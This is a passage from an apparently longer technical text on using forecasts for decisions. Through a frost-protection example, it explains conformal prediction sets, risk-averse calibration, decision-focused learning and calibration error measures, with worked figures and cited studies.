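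Their method applies the robust rule for each set size to *n* past cases kept out of training, and records the average of each quantity. It then adjusts the average upwards:

estimate = (n × average + B) / (n + 1)

Here B is the largest value the quantity can take. For the grower, the largest regret is 90, from a frost that cost 100 when protection would have cost 10. If the average regret over 99 past evenings was 3, the estimate is (99 × 3 + 90)/100, or 3.9. Averaged over possible sets of past cases, the estimate is at least the true expected regret, provided the new case comes from the same population.

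The estimates of miscoverage and regret become unreliable if a user picks a size after seeing them, because a size may look good by luck. Zhou and Zhu therefore split the past cases in two, using one half to choose the size and the other to estimate its miscoverage and regret. This leaves fewer cases for each step.

They tested the method on four simulated problems, including stock ordering and portfolio choice. Three standard ways of setting the set's size for 95% coverage all had low miscoverage but high regret. Their method came close to the best balance between the two for a given preference, though someone still has to state that preference. The grower's 95% has the same weakness as the standard rules, because it would give the same set whether heating cost 10 or 90, even though needless protection would cost nine times as much in the second case.

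## Relying on a coverage guarantee: prediction sets and worst-case choice

The grower's probabilities have so far come from a model or a count of similar nights, and either can be wrong in ways the grower cannot detect. Some researchers propose basing the decision on a guarantee that holds even if the model is poor. They use the model's output to build a *prediction set*, a list of outcomes that contains the true one with a stated probability, called its *coverage*. The grower then chooses the action that does best against the worst outcome on the list.

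### Building the set

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and others developed from the late 1990s, produces such sets from the output of any model. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, describe its common "split" version, which has four steps:

1. Set aside *n* cases that played no part in training and whose outcomes are known.
2. Give each case a score for how much its outcome surprised the model. A simple choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to what happened.
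3. For coverage of 1 − α, sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. This is the threshold.
4. For a new case, put every outcome whose score is at or below the threshold into the set.

Suppose the grower has 19 held-out evenings.

| Evenings | Forecast chance of frost | Frost? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1% to 10% | no | 0.01 to 0.10 |
| 1 | 20% | no | 0.20 |
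| 1 | 80% | yes | 0.20 |
| 1 | 35% | no | 0.35 |
| 1 | 30% | yes | 0.70 |
| 1 | 4% | yes | 0.96 |

For 90% coverage, the position is 0.9 × 20 = 18, so the threshold is 0.70. Tonight's forecast is a 6% chance of frost. "No frost" has a score of 0.06 and is included in the set, while "frost" has a score of 0.94 and is excluded. For 95% coverage, the position is 19 and the threshold is 0.96, so the set contains both outcomes. A 99% set can exclude an outcome only if there are at least 99 held-out evenings.

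The guarantee depends on *exchangeability*, meaning that listing the 19 evenings and tonight in a different order would not change their joint probability distribution. Independent draws from one population satisfy this, but a warming trend or a drifting sensor would violate it. Under exchangeability, tonight's score is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 20. It therefore has an 18 in 20 chance of being among the lowest 18, in which case the set contains the actual outcome.

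This argument does not require the model to be accurate, or even to be trained on data from the same place as the held-out cases. If the 19 evenings were recorded in the hollow, the guarantee holds there even for a model trained on data from the hillside station. A poor model leads to less informative sets. For example, a forecaster who forecasts a 20% chance of frost every night, where frost comes on 20% of nights, gets both outcomes in every 90% set.

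The 90% coverage is also an average over possible held-out records. For any one record of 19 evenings, coverage on later nights typically differs from 90% by about 7 points. With 1,000 evenings, the typical difference is about 1 point.

### From coverage to a guaranteed utility

At 90% coverage, tonight's set contains only "no frost". Leaving the crop alone then costs nothing and protecting it costs 10, so the grower leaves it alone. At 95%, the set also contains frost. Leaving the crop alone could then cost 100, so the grower protects it. Value at risk (VaR) led to the same choices at these levels.

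Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, explain why. They consider someone who wants a promise about utility that is usually kept. For each case *x*, the person picks an action a(x) and a promised utility ν(x) such that

Pr[ u(a(X), Y) ≥ ν(X) ] ≥ 1 − α

where Y is the outcome. The aim is to make the promise as high as possible on average, which is VaR maximisation averaged over cases.

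Any set with coverage 1 − α provides such a promise. Let a(x) be the worst-case choice and ν(x) the lowest utility that this action gives for any outcome in the set. If the true outcome is in the set, the utility is at least ν(x). The true outcome is in the set with probability at least 1 − α, so the promise holds at least that often. Simeone gives the same proof for a single observation. If coverage holds for that observation, and not only on average, ν(x) is a lower bound on the VaR of the chosen action.

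Kiyani and colleagues also prove that, when α is below one half, no other rule based only on the sets has a better worst case. If a rule chooses a different action, the true outcome might always be the worst one in the set for that action, even though the sets have their stated coverage.

For this goal, replacing a full probability distribution with a set need not discard useful information. Someone who knew the true probabilities could devise the best actions and the utility to promise for each. If each set contains every outcome for which the action delivers the promised utility, the set contains the true outcome exactly when the promise is met, so it has the required coverage. The worst-case rule applied to it then secures at least the same utility. *Certified Decisions* (2025) reaches a parallel result in econometrics. Minimising the worst loss over a confidence set, a set that contains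 an unknown quantity with a stated probability, gives a loss limit that holds with that probability. This method can match or beat essentially any reasonable decision that comes with such a limit.

The two invented models from the 500-night example, calibrated Model A and overconfident Model B, show how much the guarantee can help. Suppose the grower uses the 500 nights as the held-out record, and later nights have the same frequencies of frost.

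| Coverage | Model A: protect if forecast is at least | Model A: cost per night | Model B: protect if forecast is at least | Model B: cost per night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 8 | 8% | 6 |
| 95% | 20% | 6 | 8% | 6 |
| 99% | 6% | 6.8 | 2% | 6.8 |

Applying the 10% threshold directly to the forecasts costs 6 a night with Model A and 8 with Model B. Using prediction sets with 95% coverage reduces Model B's cost to 6. Model B sometimes gives low forecasts on nights with frost and 95% forecasts on mild nights. These errors raise the score threshold enough that the sets include frost on nights with an 8% forecast.

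In the 90% row, the calibrated model costs the grower more than the overconfident one, because the calibrated model's sets omit frost on nights when frost has a 20% chance. The rule's weakness, which VaR shares, is that the coverage level alone determines which nights the grower protects, as long as heating costs less than the crop is worth.

### Risk-Averse Calibration

Standard conformal scores measure how poorly an outcome fits the model's prediction, regardless of how much the outcome matters to the decision. Kiyani and colleagues' algorithm, Risk-Averse Calibration (RAC), uses the utilities to build the prediction sets. Coverage only has to reach 1 − α on average, so RAC gives higher coverage to cases where doing so lowers the worst-case utility only slightly.

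1. For each case and each possible coverage level *t*, use the model's probabilities to find the action that secures the highest utility with probability *t*. Call this utility θ(x, t).
2. Give the case the level *t* that maximises θ(x, t) + βt, where β is a reward for coverage that is the same for every case.
3. Put into the set every outcome for which the chosen action yields at least θ(x, t).
4. Using the held-out cases, find the smallest β at which the sets contain the true outcome often enough. Repeat this for each possible outcome of the new case, treating it as the true one, and keep the outcomes that fall inside their own sets.
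5. Apply the worst-case rule to the outcomes kept.

Leaving the crop alone costs the grower 0 with probability 1 − p, and protecting it always costs 10. Under RAC, the grower therefore protects the crop when p > 10/β. This is the cost-loss rule with β in place of the loss of 100, but β comes from the held-out nights, not the value of the crop. The coverage guarantee holds for any model under exchangeability, and the promised utility approaches the best possible as the model's probabilities approach the true ones.

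Kiyani and colleagues tested RAC on a public collection of chest X-rays, using 70% to train an image classifier, 10% for calibration and 20% for testing. They compared it with three other kinds of conformal set, one designed for the worst-case rule, and with calibrating the classifier and then choosing the action with the highest expected utility. They drew up the utilities with the help of an AI system.

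| Condition | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | More tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Pneumonia | 0 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Lung opacity | 1 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

The expected-utility rule had the highest average utility, but it chose no action for more than 60% of the patients who had COVID-19. With α at 2%, RAC reduced that share to under 10% and lost less than 5% of the average utility. RAC's guaranteed utility was also higher than that of the other set-based methods at every level of α, and its average realized utility was higher.

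The missed cases are partly due to the utilities in the table. For a patient who is either healthy or has COVID-19, these utilities make doing nothing better than ordering more tests unless the chance of COVID-19 exceeds 43%. If a missed case is a critical mistake, as Kiyani and colleagues call it, its utility should be much further below the others, and a doctor following the expected-utility rule would then order more tests.

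The other test used film ratings from the MovieLens dataset. Recommending a film that the user would rate *y* out of 5 had a utility of *y* − 3, and not recommending it had a utility of 0. With α at 5%, RAC recommended 75% fewer films rated 1 or 2 than the expected-utility rule did, but its average utility was 15% lower. A service could also make this trade by assigning a larger penalty to bad recommendations.

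### Averages over cases and actions

Coverage of 95% is an average over all nights, and coverage on some nights can be lower. In the 95% row for Model A, sets on nights marked 20% or 70% contain both outcomes, so they never miss. On nights marked 6%, the set contains only "no frost", and frost follows 6% of them, so coverage there is 94%. Hullman and colleagues note that no method can guarantee coverage for each individual case without assumptions about the distribution, and that applied papers sometimes misread conformal sets as "personalized" measures of uncertainty. Some methods guarantee coverage within chosen groups, but they need more data.

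The promise can also hold on average but fail often for one action. Suppose a grower protects the crop on 160 of 200 nights. Protecting costs 10 whatever happens, so the promise never fails on those nights. If frost comes on 10 of the 40 unprotected nights, the promise fails on a quarter of them, though it still holds on 95% of all nights.

*Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) requires the promise to hold with probability 1 − α within each group of cases that receive the same action. This is harder because the sets determine the actions, and the actions determine the groups in which the sets must have coverage. Its algorithm, AC-RAC, replaces RAC's single β with a separate value for each action. The sets it produces always give a valid policy, but there may be a better policy that no such sets would produce.

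On the X-ray data with α at 5%, AC-RAC was the only method whose coverage held for every action, and it made fewer critical errors. Its guaranteed utility was slightly lower than RAC's. AC-RAC chose quarantine for 2.72% of patients, while RAC, the standard conformal methods and the expected-utility rule never chose it. The average set grew only slightly, from 3.25 of the four possible diagnoses to 3.37, so in both cases the sets ruled out less than one diagnosis on average.

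These results assume that the outcome does not depend on the action. That holds for frost on the surrounding land, but a patient's recovery depends on the treatment. Zheng and Jin (2026), in *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions*, therefore build one set of outcomes for each action. Covering each action's outcome separately isn't enough. Suppose the sets for two treatments each miss the outcome for a different 10% of patients, and each miss makes that treatment look better than the other. The worst-case rule will then choose the treatment with the faulty set every time, so the chosen set will miss the outcome for 20% of patients. Zheng and Jin instead require coverage of the outcome under the action chosen using the sets, and prove that the worst-case rule is again optimal for the promised utility. In simulations and a test on email-marketing data, their method achieved higher utility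 than existing ones and kept its coverage.

### Outcomes outside the set

Like VaR, the worst-case rule takes no account of how large the loss is when the set misses.

Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, keep the sets but minimise the average loss under the worst distribution that is consistent with the coverage. That distribution puts as much probability as it can, α, on the worst outcome outside the set, if this is worse than any inside. The worst-case average loss of an action is then

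ℓ_in + α · (ℓ_out − ℓ_in)₊

where ℓ_in and ℓ_out are the action's largest losses inside and outside the set. For the 90% set, leaving the crop alone counts as 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10, and protecting it also counts as 10, so the grower is indifferent. If the crop were worth 1,000, leaving it would count as 100 and the grower would protect it. The rule treats frost as if it had the whole 10% chance that the guarantee leaves open, which brings the ratio of cost to loss back into the decision.

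Wang and Dobriban repeated the X-ray experiment with two sets of losses. With losses equivalent to the original utilities, their method had a slightly higher average loss than RAC but made fewer critical mistakes. They then multiplied the losses for the worst mismatches by ten, which lowers the threshold between no action and more tests for the patient with possible COVID-19 from 43% to about 6%. RAC's average loss rose sharply as α increased, while their method remained stable and almost eliminated critical mistakes. Its average loss was close to that of the expected-utility rule with a calibrated model, so the sets gave little or no advantage on average. The theory behind the method assumes coverage for each case, but the sets in the experiment had coverage only on average.

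Another response is to control conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss in the worst fraction of cases. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk Control*, show that the best policy for CVaR also defines a prediction set, but chooses the action by the average excess loss outside it. They tested this in a simulation of a radio transmitter that aims its beam using an imprecise estimate of the receiver's position. The target was to keep the average loss over the worst 20% of cases below 0.25. A method designed for VaR exceeded this limit in 53.4% of 500 trials, while their CVaR method never did. The VaR method was not designed to meet a CVaR limit, so the result mainly shows the risk of mistaking a VaR guarantee for a CVaR guarantee.

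### When a person reads the set

Hullman and colleagues raise a broader objection about how a person should use a prediction set. The set does not rank its members, so a grower who sees "frost, no frost" cannot tell a night with a 6% chance of frost from one with a 60% chance, and therefore cannot minimise average cost. Someone with no other information has an obvious best way to use a calibrated probability, but has one for a set only if they want to make the worst possible outcome as good as it can be.

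People also often have information that the model does not use. This can make both calibrated probabilities and conformal sets misleading, because calibration holds only on average over the cases that get the same forecast, and conformal coverage only on average over all cases. But a probability is easier to adjust. A grower who knows that the soil is wet, and will therefore release more heat overnight, can lower a 6% forecast of frost but has no clear way to adjust a prediction set.

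Another complaint is that Kiyani and colleagues fix the coverage and then maximise utility, although the decision-maker may care less about coverage than about losses. Hullman and colleagues suggest instead maximising coverage subject to a minimum utility. The frost table supports them. For Model A, the cost per night was lowest at 95% coverage, but the grower would need both the costs and the frequencies of frost to know that.

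There is only modest evidence that prediction sets help people. In an image-labelling study that Hullman and colleagues describe, some participants formed their own answer and checked whether it was in the set, while others used the set to narrow their options. Compared with showing the model's top predictions and their probabilities, sets improved accuracy by at most 4 percentage points, and that gain came on images unlike the training data. Hullman and colleagues accept that a set may prompt people to consider more possibilities, that its size can indicate a difficult case even when the guarantee is not exact, and that risk aversion may be reasonable in medicine.

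These objections are strongest against showing sets to people, and weaker against software that applies the worst-case rule for someone who wants a minimum utility on most occasions. A grower who faces the same choice every spring cares more about the total cost. That grower could instead use the held-out nights to correct the model's probabilities, then compare them with the costs. This takes a longer record, because nineteen evenings are enough for a valid 95% set but far too few to check whether frost occurs on 6% of the nights given a 6% forecast.

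## Training the model for the decision it will serve

Correcting a model's probabilities and then comparing them with the costs is a form of *predict-then-optimise*, which means fitting the most accurate model possible and then choosing the action that looks best under its forecasts. *Decision-focused learning* chooses actions the same way, but fits the model to reduce the cost of the resulting decisions, even if the forecasts become less accurate.

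Suppose a driver must choose between two routes. Route A takes 10 minutes. Route B will take 9, but the driver has only a forecast for it.

| Forecast for B | Forecast error | Route chosen | Minutes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | B | 0 |
| 10.5 | 1.5 | A | 1 |

Training for accuracy favours a model that forecasts 10.5, and training for the decision favours one that forecasts 5.

A more accurate forecast still limits how much the driver can lose. When only B's time is uncertain, the driver never loses more minutes than the forecast was wrong by, and a perfect forecast always leads to the better route. But every model makes errors, and reducing their average size can move them to where they change the choice. *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* (Elmachtoub and Grigas, 2017) illustrates this with 20 invented observations of two roads whose costs vary in a curve with one feature. Straight lines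 that minimise squared error follow the points closely but cross in the wrong place, so a driver who uses them takes the wrong road for a range of feature values. Lines that minimise the cost of the decisions fit the points very badly, but they cross in the right place and lead to no mistakes on the 20 observations.

### Regret as a training loss

*Decision regret* is the extra cost of the chosen action compared with the best action in hindsight. Let *c* be the list of true costs, ĉ the forecast of them, and w(·) the action that is cheapest under a given list. Then

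regret(ĉ, c) = c · w(ĉ) − c · w(c)

where c · w is the true cost of action *w*. For the grower, regret is 90 after an unprotected frost, 10 after needless protection and 0 otherwise. Decision-focused learning uses the average regret over past cases as its training loss.

Most models learn by gradient descent, which calculates how the loss would change if each weight were adjusted slightly, then moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. This doesn't work when the loss is regret, because a small change in the forecast usually leaves regret the same. The driver loses 1 minute for any forecast above 10 and nothing for any forecast below it, so changing a forecast from 10.5 to 10.4 leaves the loss at 1 minute, and the gradient is zero. At exactly 10, the regret jumps and has no gradient. Linear programmes have the same problem, because their best solutions lie at a finite number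 of corners and a small change in the forecast costs usually leaves the same corner best.

Elmachtoub and Grigas, who call regret the "smart predict-then-optimise" (SPO) loss, replace it during training with a substitute called SPO+:

SPO+(ĉ, c) = max over w of { (c − 2ĉ) · w } + 2ĉ · w(c) − c · w(c)

This loss is never lower than the regret. It is also convex in the forecast, so gradient methods cannot get stuck in a false minimum. If *b* is the forecast for route B, the formula reduces to max(0, 2b − 19). The loss is 2 at a forecast of 10.5 and falls steadily to 0 at 9.5, so a gradient step now lowers the forecast. To find the direction of the step, the algorithm only has to solve the route problem again with the altered costs 2ĉ − c. At a forecast of 10.5, B's altered time is 12 minutes, so A is faster under the altered costs. Since B was actually the better route, the algorithm lowers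 the forecast for B.

Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that minimising SPO+ leads to the best decisions if the data are unlimited, the model can take any form, a single action is best at the average costs, and the costs vary continuously and symmetrically around their average. *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method* (Grigas, 2021) adds bounds showing that a low SPO+ loss implies low regret.

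The grower's costs do not meet these conditions, because an unprotected crop loses either 0 or 100. If *x* is the forecast cost of leaving the crop alone and *p* is the chance of frost, the average SPO+ loss is

p · max(0, 110 − 2x) + (1 − p) · max(0, 2x − 10)

Whenever frost is less likely than not, the expected SPO+ loss is smallest at x = 5. A grower who trained with SPO+ would therefore leave the crop unprotected even at a 40% chance of frost, and lose 40 on average instead of 10. Minimising squared error would give x = 100p and the correct decision. SPO+ is better suited to quantities such as travel times, if their errors are roughly symmetrical.

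### Differentiating through the decision

Another approach makes the decision respond smoothly to the forecast. *Decision-Focused Learning* (Mandi, Kotary and colleagues, 2023) surveys the methods. If the decision problem is strictly convex, meaning its cost curves upwards in every direction, the best decision satisfies a known set of equations. Differentiating those equations shows how the decision moves when the forecast changes. Linear problems need smoothing first, by adding a small curved term to the cost or by adding random noise to the forecast and averaging the resulting decisions.

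For the two routes, a suitable curved term based on entropy would send a share 1/(1 + e^(b−10)) of the traffic along B. The regret is then 0.62 minutes for a forecast of 10.5 and 0.60 for a forecast of 10.4, so the gradient is no longer zero. At a forecast of 15, almost all the traffic takes A and the gradient nearly vanishes again. More smoothing would fix that, but it would make the smoothed decision less like the one the driver makes.

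All these methods are slow, because training normally involves solving the decision problem for every past case on every pass through the data. Some techniques store earlier solutions and solve the problem again only about 5% of the time.

### What the comparisons found

Mandi and colleagues compared ten decision-focused techniques with a model trained only for accuracy. The table covers six of their seven problems.

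| Problem | Result for the accuracy-trained model |
|---|---|
| Routes on a grid, with a linear model that matches the data | Lowest regret of all |
| The same routes, with a linear model that is badly wrong | Higher regret than nine techniques |
| Investment portfolios | Lower regret than four techniques, and slightly higher than SPO+ unless the linear model was correct |
| Routes across images of game maps | Higher regret than every technique tested |
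| Scheduling jobs around electricity prices | Higher regret than the best techniques, but lower than four others |
| Choosing items within a capacity limit | Higher regret than five techniques |
| Matching academic papers | Similar to most techniques, unless the rules on mixing fields were strict |

No technique performed best on every problem. SPO+ was the most consistent, but on the scheduling problem each training pass with it or three other techniques took almost 100 times as long as a pass of training for accuracy. Mandi and colleagues also describe a delivery-routing study with fewer than 200 training cases, in which decision-focused learning brought no benefit.

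The grid problem is the most informative because the researchers controlled how wrong the linear model was. Elmachtoub and Grigas had run a similar test. When the true relationship was close to linear, minimising squared error did about as well as SPO+, and slightly better when the data were noisy. SPO+ did better as the relationship became more curved. But with 5,000 observations, a random forest, a flexible model trained for accuracy, did about as well as a linear model trained with SPO+. Someone with plenty of data may therefore be able to switch to a more flexible model instead of changing the loss.

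*Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* (2026) reports that when the constraints changed after training, a model trained on squared error had the lowest regret in two tasks, finding short routes and choosing portfolios. This is a serious concern for decision-focused learning because real constraints, such as budgets and road closures, change.

### When each pipeline wins

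The frost models with chances of 7% and 20% show why decision-focused training has an advantage when the model family is wrong. When the true chance was 12%, the 7% model fitted the data better, but the 20% model led to the cheaper decision. Training on regret would select the 20% model.

When the model family contains the true distribution, the order reverses and maximum likelihood does at least as well as decision-focused training. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023) prove this for large samples and smooth costs in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*. Maximum likelihood fits the model that makes the data most probable, while decision-focused training chooses the model whose decisions would have cost least on the same data. For any given amount, maximum likelihood is no more likely than decision-focused training to produce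 a regret larger than that amount.

The reason is that regret discards information. Suppose a logistic curve correctly describes how the chance of frost depends on temperature. Every night's outcome helps to locate the whole curve, including the temperature at which the chance crosses 10%. Regret depends only on which side of 10% each forecast falls, so the algorithm learns less from the same nights. *Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026) gives the same explanation for the slower learning that several studies have found. For linear costs like the driver's, Elmachtoub and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Hu and others that training for accuracy can reduce regret much faster when the family is correct.

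In the 2023 theory, the preferred method switches as soon as the model family is even slightly wrong. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025) remove this jump in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* by measuring how wrong the family is. Decision-focused training is better when the error is large, but maximum likelihood can still be better at avoiding very large regrets when the error is small.

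Lan, Liao and colleagues (2025) compare the model family's error with the noise in the data in *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization*. They include a third method, which uses no model and chooses the action that would have had the lowest loss on past data.

| Error of the model family | Lowest regret | Middle | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much smaller than the noise | Maximum likelihood | Decision-focused | No model |
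| About the same as the noise | Depends on the problem | Depends on the problem | Depends on the problem |
| Much larger than the noise | No model | Decision-focused | Maximum likelihood |

Suppose the true chance of frost is 6% and the best model in a family is off by 1 percentage point. With 100 nights of data, the observed frequency typically differs from the true chance by 2.4 points, so the model's error hardly matters. With 10,000 nights, the typical difference is 0.24 points, and the model's error dominates. When the model family is wrong, more data therefore strengthen the case against maximum likelihood.

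Decision-focused training is not the best method in either of the clear cases, but it works where the method without a model is hard to apply, such as when the best action depends on many features or must satisfy constraints. The grower's choice, for example, depends on temperature, dew point and cloud cover, and few past nights will match tonight on all three.

Sometimes the most accurate forecast is of the wrong quantity. In Liu's example, a shop orders stock before it knows the demand. If each item costs 4 to order and each lost sale costs 10, the best order is the amount that demand stays at or below 60% of the time, not the average demand. Training on the shop's costs leads to that figure, and so would an accurate forecast of the full distribution. When a shop orders several products together, there may be no single set of demand figures that leads to the best order. When the constraints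 are uncertain, a plan that fits the forecast may be impossible in practice. Some researchers handle this by adding the cost of repairing the plan to the regret.

The same reasoning applies to collecting data. Liu recommends concentrating on cases near the point where the best action changes. For the grower, this means recording more nights with about a 10% chance of frost and fewer when frost is almost certain. *Decision-Focused Sequential Experimental Design* (2026) proves that collecting data this way has a statistical benefit, but only under specific assumptions about the noise.

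### Using the model for something else

A model tuned to one decision can mislead someone who faces another. A neighbour whose heating costs 15 should not heat when the chance of frost is 12%. The 20% model, which leads the grower to the right choice, would lead the neighbour to heat and pay 3 more than necessary on average. The grower would have the same problem if fuel prices rose. With an accurate model, both could use the same forecast and change only the threshold.

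The outputs may also no longer be usable as probabilities or costs. Regret stays the same if the model multiplies every forecast cost by the same positive number, so training on regret alone does not determine whether the forecasts are in minutes or hours. Similarly, if the true chance of frost is 30%, forecasts of 11% and 95% have the same regret for the grower. Neither would be safe to use in a rule that depends on the size of the probability, such as CVaR with a chosen tail.

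Elmachtoub and Grigas suggest adding some squared error to the loss. In the route example, this would move the forecast for B from 5 towards 9 without changing the choice. The squared error needs a weight, and too large a weight brings back the original conflict.

Another option is to train a model for several decisions at once. Mandi and colleagues describe work by Tang and Khalil in which one model learned several tasks, with the largest benefit when data were scarce. The method does not prepare a model for tasks that were absent from training. *DT²* (2026) takes a related approach with simulated copies of real systems. It trains the simulator to rank a set of candidate policies correctly, rather than only ensuring that the policy that performs best in simulation is a good one. A user can then compare the policies in that set, but not others.

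*Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* presents a method whose forecasts were more accurate than those of other decision-focused methods in the two tasks with shifted constraints. But the paper notes that the method is still biased towards decision quality, possibly at the expense of accuracy.

These replies are strongest when the decision is fixed, its costs are known and nobody else will use the forecasts, as may be true for a company that solves the same routing problem every day. They are weaker for a public frost service, where one forecast has to serve users with different crops and fuel bills. The usual approach there is to calibrate the forecast. *Algorithms with Calibrated Machine Learning Predictions* (Vitercik, Wikum and Shen, 2025) lists calibration and decision-focused learning as separate lines of research and describes combining them as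 future work.

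## When calibration is enough to act on a forecast

Calibrating a public forecast is useful because every user who applies the plug-in rule with their own loss function then does at least as well, on average, as with any other rule that uses only the forecast.

### The proof

Let P(f = v) be the share of nights on which the forecast is *v*, and let a rule assign an action a(v) to each forecast. The rule's average utility is

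Σᵥ P(f = v) · [ v · u(a(v), frost) + (1 − v) · u(a(v), no frost) ]

When forecasts are calibrated, frost follows a fraction *v* of the forecasts of *v*, which justifies the weights in the brackets. The action at one forecast does not affect the bracket for any other, so the best rule maximizes each bracket separately, as the plug-in action does by definition. Choosing at random between actions cannot do better, because it gives an average of their brackets, which cannot exceed the largest. The same argument works for any number of outcomes and any utilities.

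With the calibrated Model A from the 500-night example, the grower's 10% threshold costs 6 a night, compared with 6.8 for a 5% threshold and 8 for a 50% threshold.

Calibration is also necessary for a forecast to suit every user. If frost occurs on 15% of the nights when the forecast is 6%, anyone whose ratio of cost to loss is between 6% and 15% chooses the wrong action on those nights.

A second benefit of calibration is that the average loss equals the loss the forecasts imply, which *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) calls "no surprises." Under Model A's forecasts, a grower expects to pay 6 a night and pays 6 on average. Under the overconfident Model B, the grower expects to pay 4.2 a night but pays 8 on average.

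### What the proof leaves out

The proof compares only rules that depend on the forecast alone. Suppose frost follows 15% of clear evenings and 1% of overcast ones, the two are equally common, and a calibrated model gives 8% on both. A grower following the plug-in rule never protects the crop, at an average cost of 8. A grower who also looks at the sky protects it only on clear evenings, at an average cost of 5.5. Calibration therefore does not guarantee the right action on an individual night.

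Calibration doesn't make a forecast useful either, as the example of the forecaster who announces 20% every night showed. Adding detail to a calibrated forecast, while keeping it calibrated, can lower the plug-in rule's average loss but can't raise it, because a user who gained nothing from the detail could ignore it. Vitercik and colleagues tested the value of detail on records of 110,204 hospital admissions, using forecasts to decide which patients to examine first for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. One forecast gave each patient one of only two probabilities, so the schedule had to order many patients at random. A calibrated forecast with more levels consistently reduced the losses from delay.

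Calibration over a long sequence doesn't require knowledge of the weather. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who knows only the past forecasts and outcomes can become calibrated over time, even if an opponent picks the outcomes. The forecaster has to randomise, because otherwise the opponent could choose no frost whenever the forecast was above 50% and frost whenever it was not.

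### The size of an error and its cost

Real forecasts are never perfectly calibrated, and the size of a calibration error does not determine its cost. The table shows four errors and how much more each costs the grower than acting on the true frequency would.

| Forecast | True frequency | Error, in points | Action | Extra cost per night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 15% | 9 | leave | 5 |
| 60% | 90% | 30 | protect | 0 |
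| 9% | 11% | 2 | leave | 1 |
| 12% | 7% | 5 | protect | 3 |

A forecast error causes a loss only when the forecast and the true frequency are on opposite sides of the threshold. The loss is then 100 times the distance from the true frequency to the threshold, which is never more than 100 times the error. The grower's average loss is therefore at most 100 times the ECE. Model B's ECE of 0.088 limits the average loss to 8.8 a night, but the actual average is 2, all from the nights when it forecasts 8% and the true frequency is 20%. Its largest error, forecasting 95% when the true frequency is 70%, causes no loss because both are above the threshold.

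Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, measure the cost directly. For one decision problem, they calculate how much the average payoff would rise if each forecast were replaced by the frequency observed after it. Their *Calibration Decision Loss* (CDL) is the largest such gain over all decision problems with payoffs between 0 and 1. It is zero exactly when the forecasts are calibrated. They prove that

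ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2 · ECE

CDL is close to the lower limit when small errors are spread over many forecasts. Suppose the forecasts range evenly from 5% to 100% and each is 5 points too high. The grower makes the wrong choice only when the forecast is between 10% and 15%, about one night in twenty, and loses an average of 0.13 a night over all nights. If the forecast were instead 12% every night and the true probability 7%, the ECE would still be 0.05, but the grower would lose an average of 3 a night.

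CDL is a maximum over all decisions, but problems like the grower's are enough to estimate it within a factor of two, by a formula of Hu and Wu's that Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) restate in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*. For a crop worth 1, CDL is between one and two times the loss from trusting the forecasts at the protection cost where that loss is largest. For Model B, that cost is just under 0.95, because its user still protects on nights marked 95%, when frost has only a 70% chance. The loss is 0.05 a night, so CDL is between 0.05 and 0.10.

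### Swap regret

*Swap regret* is how much a decision-maker could have gained by replacing one action with another every time they chose it. A grower who follows Model B leaves the crop alone on 400 nights. Frost comes on 7.5% of them, and protecting on all 400 would have cost more. The grower protects on the other 100 nights, when frost comes 70% of the time, and leaving the crop alone on all of those would also have cost more. Swap regret is therefore zero, although correcting the forecasts would save 2 a night. Corrected forecasts would let the grower treat the 100 nights marked 8% differently from the other 300 unprotected nights, whereas a swap changes the action on all 400.

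CDL still equals the largest swap regret over all decision problems, because some problems have a separate action for every forecast. In those problems, swapping actions can achieve anything that correcting forecasts can.

Low swap regret is easier to achieve than calibration. *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents* (Roth and Shi, 2024) constructs forecasts that are not calibrated but have little average error over selected groups of cases. For yes-or-no outcomes, the average swap regret of anyone who trusts these forecasts shrinks roughly as 1/√*T* over *T* forecasts, which is the best possible rate. Hu and Wu obtain about the same rate for CDL. But no method can reduce ECE that fast when an opponent picks the outcomes.

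### Errors that a smooth measure misses

Machine-learning researchers often prefer calibration measures that barely change when the forecasts barely change. One is the *smooth calibration error*, which multiplies each forecast's error by a weight that may vary only gradually with the forecast, then takes the largest average any such weighting can produce. Because the weights vary gradually, errors in opposite directions at nearly equal forecasts cancel out.

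*Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (Hartline, Wu and Yang, 2025) shows why a small smooth calibration error doesn't make a forecast safe to act on. Suppose a model gives a 50.01% chance of rain on half of all days, when it never rains, and 49.99% on the other half, when it always does. The smooth calibration error is about 0.01%, since moving every forecast to 50% would make them calibrated, while the expected calibration error (ECE) is 50.01%. Someone who takes an umbrella when the forecast exceeds 50% is wrong every day.

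Their remedy is to add random noise to the forecasts before anyone acts on them. With enough noise, the two forecasts become almost indistinguishable, and the umbrella owner is right about half the time. Someone with a record of past days could do far better by reversing the forecasts. In general, if the forecasts are an average distance ε from a calibrated set, suitable noise reduces ECE and CDL to the order of √ε, and no other way of processing forecasts one at a time gives a better order. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (2026) also finds that smooth calibration protects decision-makers only if they add noise.

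### Measures that can be checked

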